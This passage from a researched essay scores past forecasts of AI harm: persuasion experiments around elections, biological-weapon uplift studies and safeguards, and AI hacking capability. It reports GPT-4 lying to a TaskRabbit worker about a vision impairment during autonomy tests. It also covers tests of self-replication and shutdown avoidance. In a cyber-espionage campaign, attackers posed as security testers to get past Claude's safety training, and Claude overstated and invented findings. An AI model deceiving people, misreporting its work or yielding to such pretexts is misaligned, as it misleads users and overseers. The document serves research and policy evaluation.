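The year's most famous case fits their argument. A street magician cloned President Biden's voice for a recorded phone call telling people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. He said it took 20 minutes and cost a dollar, but a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the security expert Bruce Schneier points out that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about relief efforts after two hurricanes.

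Kapoor and Narayanan were also evaluating their own prediction, since they had argued in 2023 that LLaMA would not cause a wave of misinformation. Their method suits the single images and recordings that made news in 2024. It is less useful for assessing the 2020 warnings, which were about the danger of text produced in large volumes. Knowing that a forger could make one fake cheaply by hand doesn't help much in estimating the cost of a million different messages, or of a separate conversation with every voter.

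### Persuasion in conversation

Researchers have since tested conversation directly and found large effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and the control group's, so a 10-point effect means that their average was 10 points higher, not that one person in ten changed sides.

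The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted people's views by 11.8 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained a month after participants talked to GPT-4o.

The evidence gave less support to some common fears. Tailoring arguments to the individual never added more than one point. Model size had only a moderate effect, with a tenfold increase in training computation associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. Size is therefore a poor guide to the danger of persuasion by next-generation models.

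Small models can also catch up with larger ones. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama's weights are open, so outsiders could use the same method.

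The 2025 team suggested that AI might come to surpass even elite human persuaders. Within about a year, several of them had tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. The human competitors included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes.

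| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with under 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

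The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. This creates an incentive to favour quantity over accuracy. In the earlier 2025 experiments, when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

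Five to ten months later, however, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the team could survey again. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

### Why elections can stay the same

These findings are compatible with the quiet elections of 2024. The experiments paid people to have a political conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will do that for a campaign unprompted. If one in 50 did, the average shift across the whole electorate would be 0.02 × 12.9, or about 0.26 points, on the day of the conversation, and 0.02 × 1.9, or about 0.04 points, months later. A rival campaign with the same tool would cancel some of that. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. If they do, this estimate is too low.

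Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution limits the influence of AI-generated falsehoods, which are cheaper to produce but still have to compete for the same readers. They also say that people look for claims that suit their worldview and already have plenty, so extra falsehoods mostly reach partisans who believe them anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that online messages vary much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation, that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone instead of attacking an opponent, because a hidden fake could bring lawsuits or damage their reputation.

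None of these limits is permanent. The canvassers in the 2026 experiments earned £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £33 in wages, whereas an AI can hold thousands of them at once for very little. Distribution is no obstacle for a company that already runs a popular chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people talk to such chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The GPT-3 paper listed ways outsiders could misuse a model, but did not include this risk from the companies themselves.

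Outside the laboratory, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI to exchange messages with members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a news report, a case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election and the threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026, but give no figures for how many people such operations reached. Threat reports are of limited use for measuring reach, because a developer can see what its model wrote for an operation, but the audience is usually on someone else's platform.

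### What poor detection could hide

If readers cannot recognise machine-written text, a count of known cases will be too low. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their database may be missing many entries, although a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which covered a longer period, had only 133. The same problem affects a British survey cited in UK Election Analysis' *The AI election that wasn't*. About 6 per cent of respondents remembered seeing a political deepfake, but anyone fooled by one would not remember it as a deepfake. Over 90 per cent were worried about deepfakes, far more than remembered seeing one.

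Poor detection weakens the Turing Institute's first reason, that AI content was scarce, because researchers can only count what they identify. It weakens the second much less, because a reader who already agrees with a false post can hardly be persuaded further, whoever wrote it. People are also known to have started the largest false stories in the American campaign, though hidden AI text could have amplified them.

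Platforms can find an influence operation without recognising its text, and Buchanan and colleagues recommended looking for the fake accounts that spread a message. A campaign big enough to swing a national vote would need many accounts or a large audience, though a small effect in a close race could still go unnoticed. Sam Stockwell, who led the Turing Institute's work, was reassured by the lack of evidence that AI had changed an election result, but in UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) he called for researchers to get better access to platform data.

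### Scoring the predictions

Most warnings from 2020 and 2021 had no deadline, so the table marks none of them late. The clearest false alarm came later, when commentators tied the danger to the 2024 elections. That verdict applies to the models and methods of that year, but it is weak evidence about persuasive conversation, which those elections barely tested.

| Prediction | What happened | Score |
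|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 2020: no immediate threat from less skilled users | OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors by March 2022 | Overtaken within two years |
| Spam | More prominent by 2022 than OpenAI had expected | Borne out |
| Misinformation | Real use in 2024, but no proven effect on results | Right about the use; large harm unproven |
| Phishing, essay fraud, pretexting, abuse of legal processes | Neither OpenAI's 2022 review nor the election studies measured them | No score |
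| Steadier models will interest malicious groups more | Influence operations reportedly hold AI conversations by 2026 | Borne out; reach unknown |
| McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020: extremists will succeed with models that lack safeguards | Open models spread from 2023; these studies did not measure recruitment | Condition met; harm unproven |
| CSET, 2021: GPT-3 can help people write persuasive disinformation | Readers found its propaganda nearly as persuasive as the real thing | Ability borne out |
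| Commentators: AI fakes will sway the 2024 elections | No conclusive evidence of a changed result | False alarm |
| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023: LLaMA will not cause a wave of misinformation | They found no such wave through 2024 | Borne out for that period |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: AI could surpass elite human persuaders | It did so in experiments by 2026 | Borne out for text conversations |
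| *Not on the GPT-3 list:* racist role-play | OpenAI named it as a notable abuse in 2022 | Miss |

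## Biological weapons: warnings from GPT-4 onward

Hugh Zhang wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-2, but he made an exception for technology that could help people engineer viruses. Since 2023, AI companies have warned that their models may be close to providing such help. To test these warnings without waiting for an attack, researchers have measured uplift, which is how much a model improves people's ability to do a dangerous task. They usually give some volunteers a model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do on a safe substitute for the task.

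### GPT-4 and its testers

Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked outside specialists to test early versions for dangerous uses. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that came with the model, reports their findings on nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. The information was already public but hard to find, and GPT-4 could explain it in terms a non-expert would understand. OpenAI thought this would be most useful to people without formal scientific training.

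Many of GPT-4's answers were too vague or impractical to use, or contained mistakes that could delay an attacker. Long, multi-step instructions were especially unreliable. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a biological weapon, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to get. The testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to use the model this way. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 made the information an attacker would need easier to obtain, and its evidence supported that. It did not claim that the model was already dangerous.

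Some specialists were less worried than OpenAI. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed by Gaulkin (2023) in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do*, had spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, mostly a version without safety training, and said, "I didn't think it was that scary." Her tests covered disinformation, hacking and the sabotage of military data, so her impression is weak evidence about biology. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, noted that GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after obtaining materials.

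John Burden, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to making such a weapon. He would have worried much more about a public copy of GPT-4 without its safety training, since anyone with enough resources could train it further on chemistry. OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameters, so the model's record cannot show whether he was right.

### Amodei's forecast to the Senate

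On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether models could supply this knowledge, and found that they could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that they would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" if nobody put appropriate guardrails and mitigations in place (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*).

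Fox News quoted a spoken version of this sentence without the condition, so people who know the forecast from the news may not realise it was conditional. The forecast was a next-generation claim about ability, covering July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei expected this ability to widen the range of people who could carry out a large attack, but he did not predict that anyone would. He gave no probability beyond "substantial", which could mean 10 per cent or 60.

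Amodei's extrapolation was less precise than it sounded. He told the senators that a system's power is roughly the product of the number of chips used to train it, their speed, and the efficiency of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplying these figures gives growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32-fold over two years at the slowest rates and 8,000-fold over three years at the fastest. Even this range describes only what goes into a model. Nobody has a formula for converting that into knowledge of biology, so the forecast depended on Anthropic's interpretation of its own study, which Amodei described only in outline.

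Later in 2023, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn objected to this kind of evidence in *Propaganda or Science*, which checked the sources that a policy paper had cited to support restricting open models. The best were statements by Anthropic based on data that outsiders could not see, and the others led back to a single experiment without a control group. Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed account could help an attacker, and Amodei offered senators private briefings. But the criticism about control groups was sound, because if a chatbot tells students something alarming, the researchers still have to show that the students would not have found it with a search engine.

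### The planning studies of 2024

In January 2024, two studies made that comparison. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), RAND, an American research organisation, had experts play the part of attackers. It assigned 12 three-person teams to four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan for an attack, with up to 80 hours' work per person.

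Eight specialists in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for operations gets √(9 × 1) = 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. The geometric mean suits these plans because an attack fails if either the biology or the operations are unworkable.

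Teams with the first model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the second scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams, whose members had little experience of biology or language models, had access to a model and still produced the worst and third-worst of 15 plans. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond these models' abilities as assistants. Their data can't support a conclusion that strong, because only four teams worked without a model and differences between people could easily have hidden a modest effect. They acknowledged that they had not measured how far short the models fell, so the study could not show whether the next generation would close the gap.

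OpenAI's study was larger but tested less of the process. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone to find the information needed for a particular attack. GPT-4 raised average accuracy on a 10-point scale by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought even that might be an overstatement, since finding information is not the same as producing a weapon.

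Critics also argued that OpenAI's statistical test was too strict. OpenAI had applied a correction that makes it harder for any one result to count as significant. Researchers use such corrections because a study that compares many outcomes will probably find a difference by chance. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The correction lowers that chance but makes the study more likely to miss a real effect. That tradeoff is sensible in most research, but less so in a study meant to give early warning, where missing a real effect is the worse mistake.

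### The precautions of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic said its policy required them for any model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for any model it could not yet show was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that it would help such people.

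This was strictly a cannot-rule-out claim. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not "claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic used separate AI classifiers to check users' requests and the model's answers and to block a small class of dangerous material. It did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up. More than 100 security controls protected the model's parameters from theft.

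OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" of this ability. It reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold and that a series of small improvements could cross it.

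The test results were mixed. All the models that OpenAI compared, including the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 per cent on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Because GPT-4o also did so, this result does not explain why ChatGPT agent in particular needed new safeguards. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. ChatGPT agent's clearest advantage was in searching the literature. It correctly answered four of ten questions that depended on finding obscure publications, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

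OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to use a version without refusals for three to five hours each. They thought it could save days of research, especially for graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back months. The main worry was a resourceful novice who persisted despite them.

Neither decision confirms Amodei's forecast, but neither will count as a false alarm if the model turns out to have lacked the dangerous ability. When Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7, it acknowledged that near-future models might need stronger protection. A few months later it gave Opus 4 that protection, but only as a precaution.

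A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a danger for every model can never be wrong, so the phrase is informative only if the developer sometimes does rule a danger out. Anthropic did so when it decided that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards.

### The laboratory trial

While the companies were making these decisions, Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, was testing whether models help beginners in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instruction and had to find out which methods and materials to use.

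The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4 and o3, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, and five without.

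| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The subject experts and the superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, expected models to more than double the success rate. They were wrong, and they also overestimated how well beginners would do with the internet alone. But so few beginners succeeded that the difference between the group with models and the group without was about one person.

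Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that beginners with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as those without, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true ratio lies in that range, which runs from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. The estimated chance of at least some benefit was 85.5 per cent.

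A null result of this kind neither confirms nor refutes the warning. If language models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely. The chance of a null result was 64 per cent if there was a doubling and about 95 per cent if there was no effect. After the null result, that person should put the probability of a doubling at 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95), or about 40 per cent, down only from 50. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73 per cent chance of detecting, the same calculation gives 22 per cent.

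The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform what beginners could do, but poor evidence about smaller effects. It also does little to strengthen or weaken the case for the precautions taken in 2025, because Anthropic and OpenAI had said they were uncertain, and an interval that includes both no effect and a doubling is consistent with that.

The trial was partly easier than a real attempt because it left out some obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified others. It was also harder in some ways, since participants could work only in four-hour sessions and had only four hours' training in using language models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of their funders. They consulted it on parts of the design but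 gave it no control over the design.

### Knowledge and laboratory skill

Sceptics have long argued that answering questions about biology is different from doing laboratory work. Much of this work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by watching and repeating, such as recognising healthy cells by eye. The trial gives this argument some support. The models did very well on written tests of biology, but beginners who used them rarely finished the work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did not do better, and their belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth.

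The history of bioterrorism also supports the other side. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, also tried to use a biological weapon and failed. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium, the kind of gap a good AI assistant might fill.

In late October 2026, scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, published a direct reply to the sceptics. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so nobody should rely on inexperience for protection. One result from the trial supports this argument. Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to struggle to grow cells without contaminating them, a skill usually learned from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the internet-only group succeeded,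 as did 69 per cent of the group with models, which succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. But growing cells was only one of the three core tasks, and the low completion rate for all three shows that basic skill was not enough for most participants.

A week later, SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of why people in the trial had failed. It looked at choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, a step that needs no manual skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the participants with models had requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) went on to produce the right result, which suggests that most failed at the bench.

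The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues excluded everyone who had used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt, which left 29 people. Twelve of them had succeeded, or 41 per cent, about twice the original rate. This figure may be too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, bad advice from the models seems to explain much of what had looked like clumsiness.

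Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and are better at handling badly written questions. They think a new trial could find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore a weaker guide to current models, which have improved at the step where many participants went wrong. Beginners with 2026 models might still fail, though, since more than half of the participants who made the right choices failed at the hands-on work. SecureBio also has a professional interest in the subject, because it designs such tests and assessed ChatGPT agent for OpenAI.

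### The forecast after its deadline

Amodei's forecast had not come true by July 2025, the early end of his range, because AI systems still could not "fill in all the missing pieces". In the trial running that month, the models recommended the wrong materials. Guardrails cannot explain the result, since the trial ran without safety classifiers. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent also found errors that could delay someone by months.

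The evidence for July 2026 comes mostly from the developers. Anthropic has since revised its safety policy, and its 2026 system cards use two thresholds, CB-1 for significant help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. Anthropic judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. If it is right about CB-1, Amodei's forecast had nearly come true by then, although significant help is less than supplying everything that is missing. But this is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of beginners using models from 2026. On this evidence, the forecast had not come true after two years and is undecided after three.

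The condition about guardrails doesn't change this score, because the forecast was about ability, and researchers can test a model with its safeguards switched off. The condition matters more in explaining why there has been no attack. Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to their leading models by the summer of 2025, which may have stopped some people. But Amodei had told the senators that someone could steal a model or adapt an open one, and filters on a company's servers would not stop that person.

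The lack of an attack is also weak evidence about ability, since very few people have ever tried to make such a weapon. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reported in October 2026 that there was no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. A person quietly using a chatbot would be harder to notice. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models for pathogen work that may have been meant for weapons. Some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report on an analysis in The New York Times. Such laboratories already employ trained biologists, so these cases don't fit the amateur scenario that the 2025 precautions addressed.

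Warnings have begun to shift from chatbots to models built specifically for biology. According to enikos.gr, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk fairly small but thinks these specialized models could change that. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists from Stanford and the Arc Institute have used models trained on genomes to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Language models could reduce the expertise needed to use such tools, since Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can take the first steps in operating them. Harm from these tools would come by a different route from the one Amodei described in 2023, so his forecast should get little credit if it occurs.

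In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), published in September, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, expected biology to have its own "Mythos moment". He said that within a year there could also be either a disruption of a commercial system on the scale of the Hugging Face hack, in which OpenAI's models broke into another AI company, or "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident". He qualified this with "potentially" and, unlike the experts who have put numbers on the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic, gave no probability. A hack on that scale could happen without any biological weapon, so anyone who scores the claim in September 2027 should score the two separately.

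## Cyberattacks and autonomous action: warnings from GPT-4 onward

The Hugging Face hack that Hausenloy used as a yardstick happened in July 2026. Three years earlier, outside testers had found OpenAI's GPT-4 poor at hacking and unable to operate on the internet without help. Warnings about this kind of danger are easier to check than warnings about biological weapons, because a tester can let a model attack a copy of a real program and see whether the attack works, without any laboratory work.

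### GPT-4's results

Before GPT-4's launch, outside security experts tested it as a hacking tool. It could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough, but it was bad at writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. It was no better than existing tools at scouting a network, breaking in or moving around inside. It was more useful for deception, and wrote realistic phishing emails when given background on the target. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "not vastly superior" to earlier models in this field, though it might make some steps of an attack cheaper.

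OpenAI also asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could act independently. ARC connected the model to a program that ran its commands and let it delegate work to copies of itself. ARC tested whether GPT-4, given a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and avoid shutdown, and found it "ineffective" at this.

The best-known episode from the tests makes GPT-4 seem more autonomous than it was. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. Beth Barnes, who led the testing team, explained in a June 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, that a human had done the web browsing on the model's instructions because the team had no good way to connect it to the internet.

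In December 2023 the same team, by then a separate non-profit called METR, published more systematic tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The team built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. An agent is a language model run in a loop by a program, which gives the model a goal, carries out each action the model writes, and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Each agent tried 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to obtaining the university login of a student who had agreed to be the target.

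The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but did not overcome the difficulties they met. In the phishing task, GPT-4 researched someone else with the target's name and based its email on that person. The testers overrode the models' refusals, so safety training doesn't explain the failures.

Kinniment and colleagues' real concern was what they called autonomous replication and adaptation, a system's ability to earn money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a strategy fails. They thought this was considerably harder than the tasks their agents had failed, and judged the agents far from capable of it.

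### What the testers expected of successors

Neither OpenAI nor the testers extended these findings to later models. OpenAI noted that ARC had not been able to train GPT-4 further for the tasks and had not tested the final version, which was better at solving problems. It wrote that new abilities "often emerge in more powerful models", and was particularly concerned about the abilities to make long-term plans and to gather power and resources. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their tests gave no good assurance about a "next generation" of models, for example one with 100 times as much effective computation, unless developers also ran tests during training.

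These are weak claims about the next generation of models. They included no date or probability, so a harmless successor would not have refuted them, and they deserve only modest credit for what came later. Barnes was more specific in her interview. She wanted companies to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, not only before releasing it, because use inside the company could be "almost as risky as deployment to everyone".

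### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4's launch, Anthropic noticed that a group it linked to the Chinese state was using the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI.

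People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work between these steps. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The operators got past Claude's safety training by posing as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

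Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group also relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, which suggests that the AI contributed speed and coordination more than invention. Anthropic named none of the victims, and its figure of 80 to 90 per cent is an estimate from its own records that outsiders cannot check.

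Even so, the campaign is evidence of real misuse, which capability tests cannot provide. Claude also performed the same tasks at which GPT-4 had been no better than existing tools. Anthropic reported that in its own evaluations, cyber ability had doubled in six months. One doubling is not enough to extrapolate from, but the next large increase came within six months of the report.

### Claude Mythos Preview

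Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April 2026, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and an automated testing tool had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it.

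Anthropic supported its decision with test results, which The Decoder set out beside those of its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 | 181 |
| Known flaws reproduced in open-source software (the CyberGym test) | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Fully patched programs taken over completely, in a test on about 1,000 projects | 1 | 10 |

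The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had early access to Mythos and ran its own tests. Mythos succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time, as Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported. Before April 2025, no model could complete those tasks. In AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack, Mythos completed every step in 3 of 10 runs, and AISI later reported 6 of 10.

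Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that one failure ends the run. A model that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps will then complete about 3 per cent of its runs (0.9^32). It would have to succeed at 96.3 per cent of steps to complete 30 per cent of runs, and at 98.4 per cent to complete 60 per cent. Real attacks are less regular, since some steps are harder than others and an agent can try again. But a modest gain in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes an attack into one that often does. The calculation fits the tests of 2023, in which agents managed many steps of tasks they could not finish.

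The increase from 3 runs to 6 may be due to chance. If nothing had changed, a rise at least that large would still occur about 18 per cent of the time, according to a standard test for small samples. AISI also acknowledged that its simulated targets had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

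### The dispute over Mythos

Cal Newport argued that Mythos's ability was not new. He granted that researchers in the 2024 study had told GPT-4 about the flaws, whereas Mythos could find them from scratch. But Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 unknown flaws, some decades old. Newport judged Mythos's improvement by its CyberGym score, and thought the rise of about 16 points was "solid incremental progress", not a nightmare.

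That choice of test makes the change look small. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and Opus 4.6 already scored 67 per cent, which left Mythos little room to improve. Mythos still roughly halved the failure rate, from 33.4 per cent to 16.9. The greatest change was in writing exploits, where Opus 4.6 had hardly ever succeeded.

Newport also cited security researchers who had looked at particular findings. One of them, Philo Groves, noted that the Firefox attack worked only with common security features disabled and built on flaws Opus had already discovered. This is a good objection to reading the 181 exploits as 181 ways to break into an ordinary user's computer. The count measures one part of an attack, at which Mythos was far better than Opus 4.6.

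A second experiment that Newport cited gives his argument less support. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE gave eight small open-weights models code containing one of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, and all eight found it. A reader commenting below Newport's article quoted AISLE's caveat that it had given the models the faulty function directly, often with hints, and that their performance was an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. AISLE thought a well-designed program around the model could narrow the search in the same way, but the reader objected that it had not demonstrated this. The reader also pointed out that a post by Hugging Face's chief executive, which Newport had cited as further evidence, was about the same experiment.

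Some of the best evidence against the charge of hype came from maintainers of widely used software who do not work for AI companies. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main developers of Linux, said that AI-generated security reports had been obviously wrong and "kind of funny" for months, until "the world switched" about a month before he spoke. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, wrote that he was spending hours a day on such reports.

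However, very few people had access to Mythos, so the maintainers were describing the effect of AI tools in general. Their accounts are evidence against the idea that AI hacking is mostly publicity, but they also support Newport's claim that other models could already do some of what Mythos did. Simon Willison, the developer who had written about GPT-2's falling cost, thought calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but he expected Anthropic's caution to be justified. He also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws.

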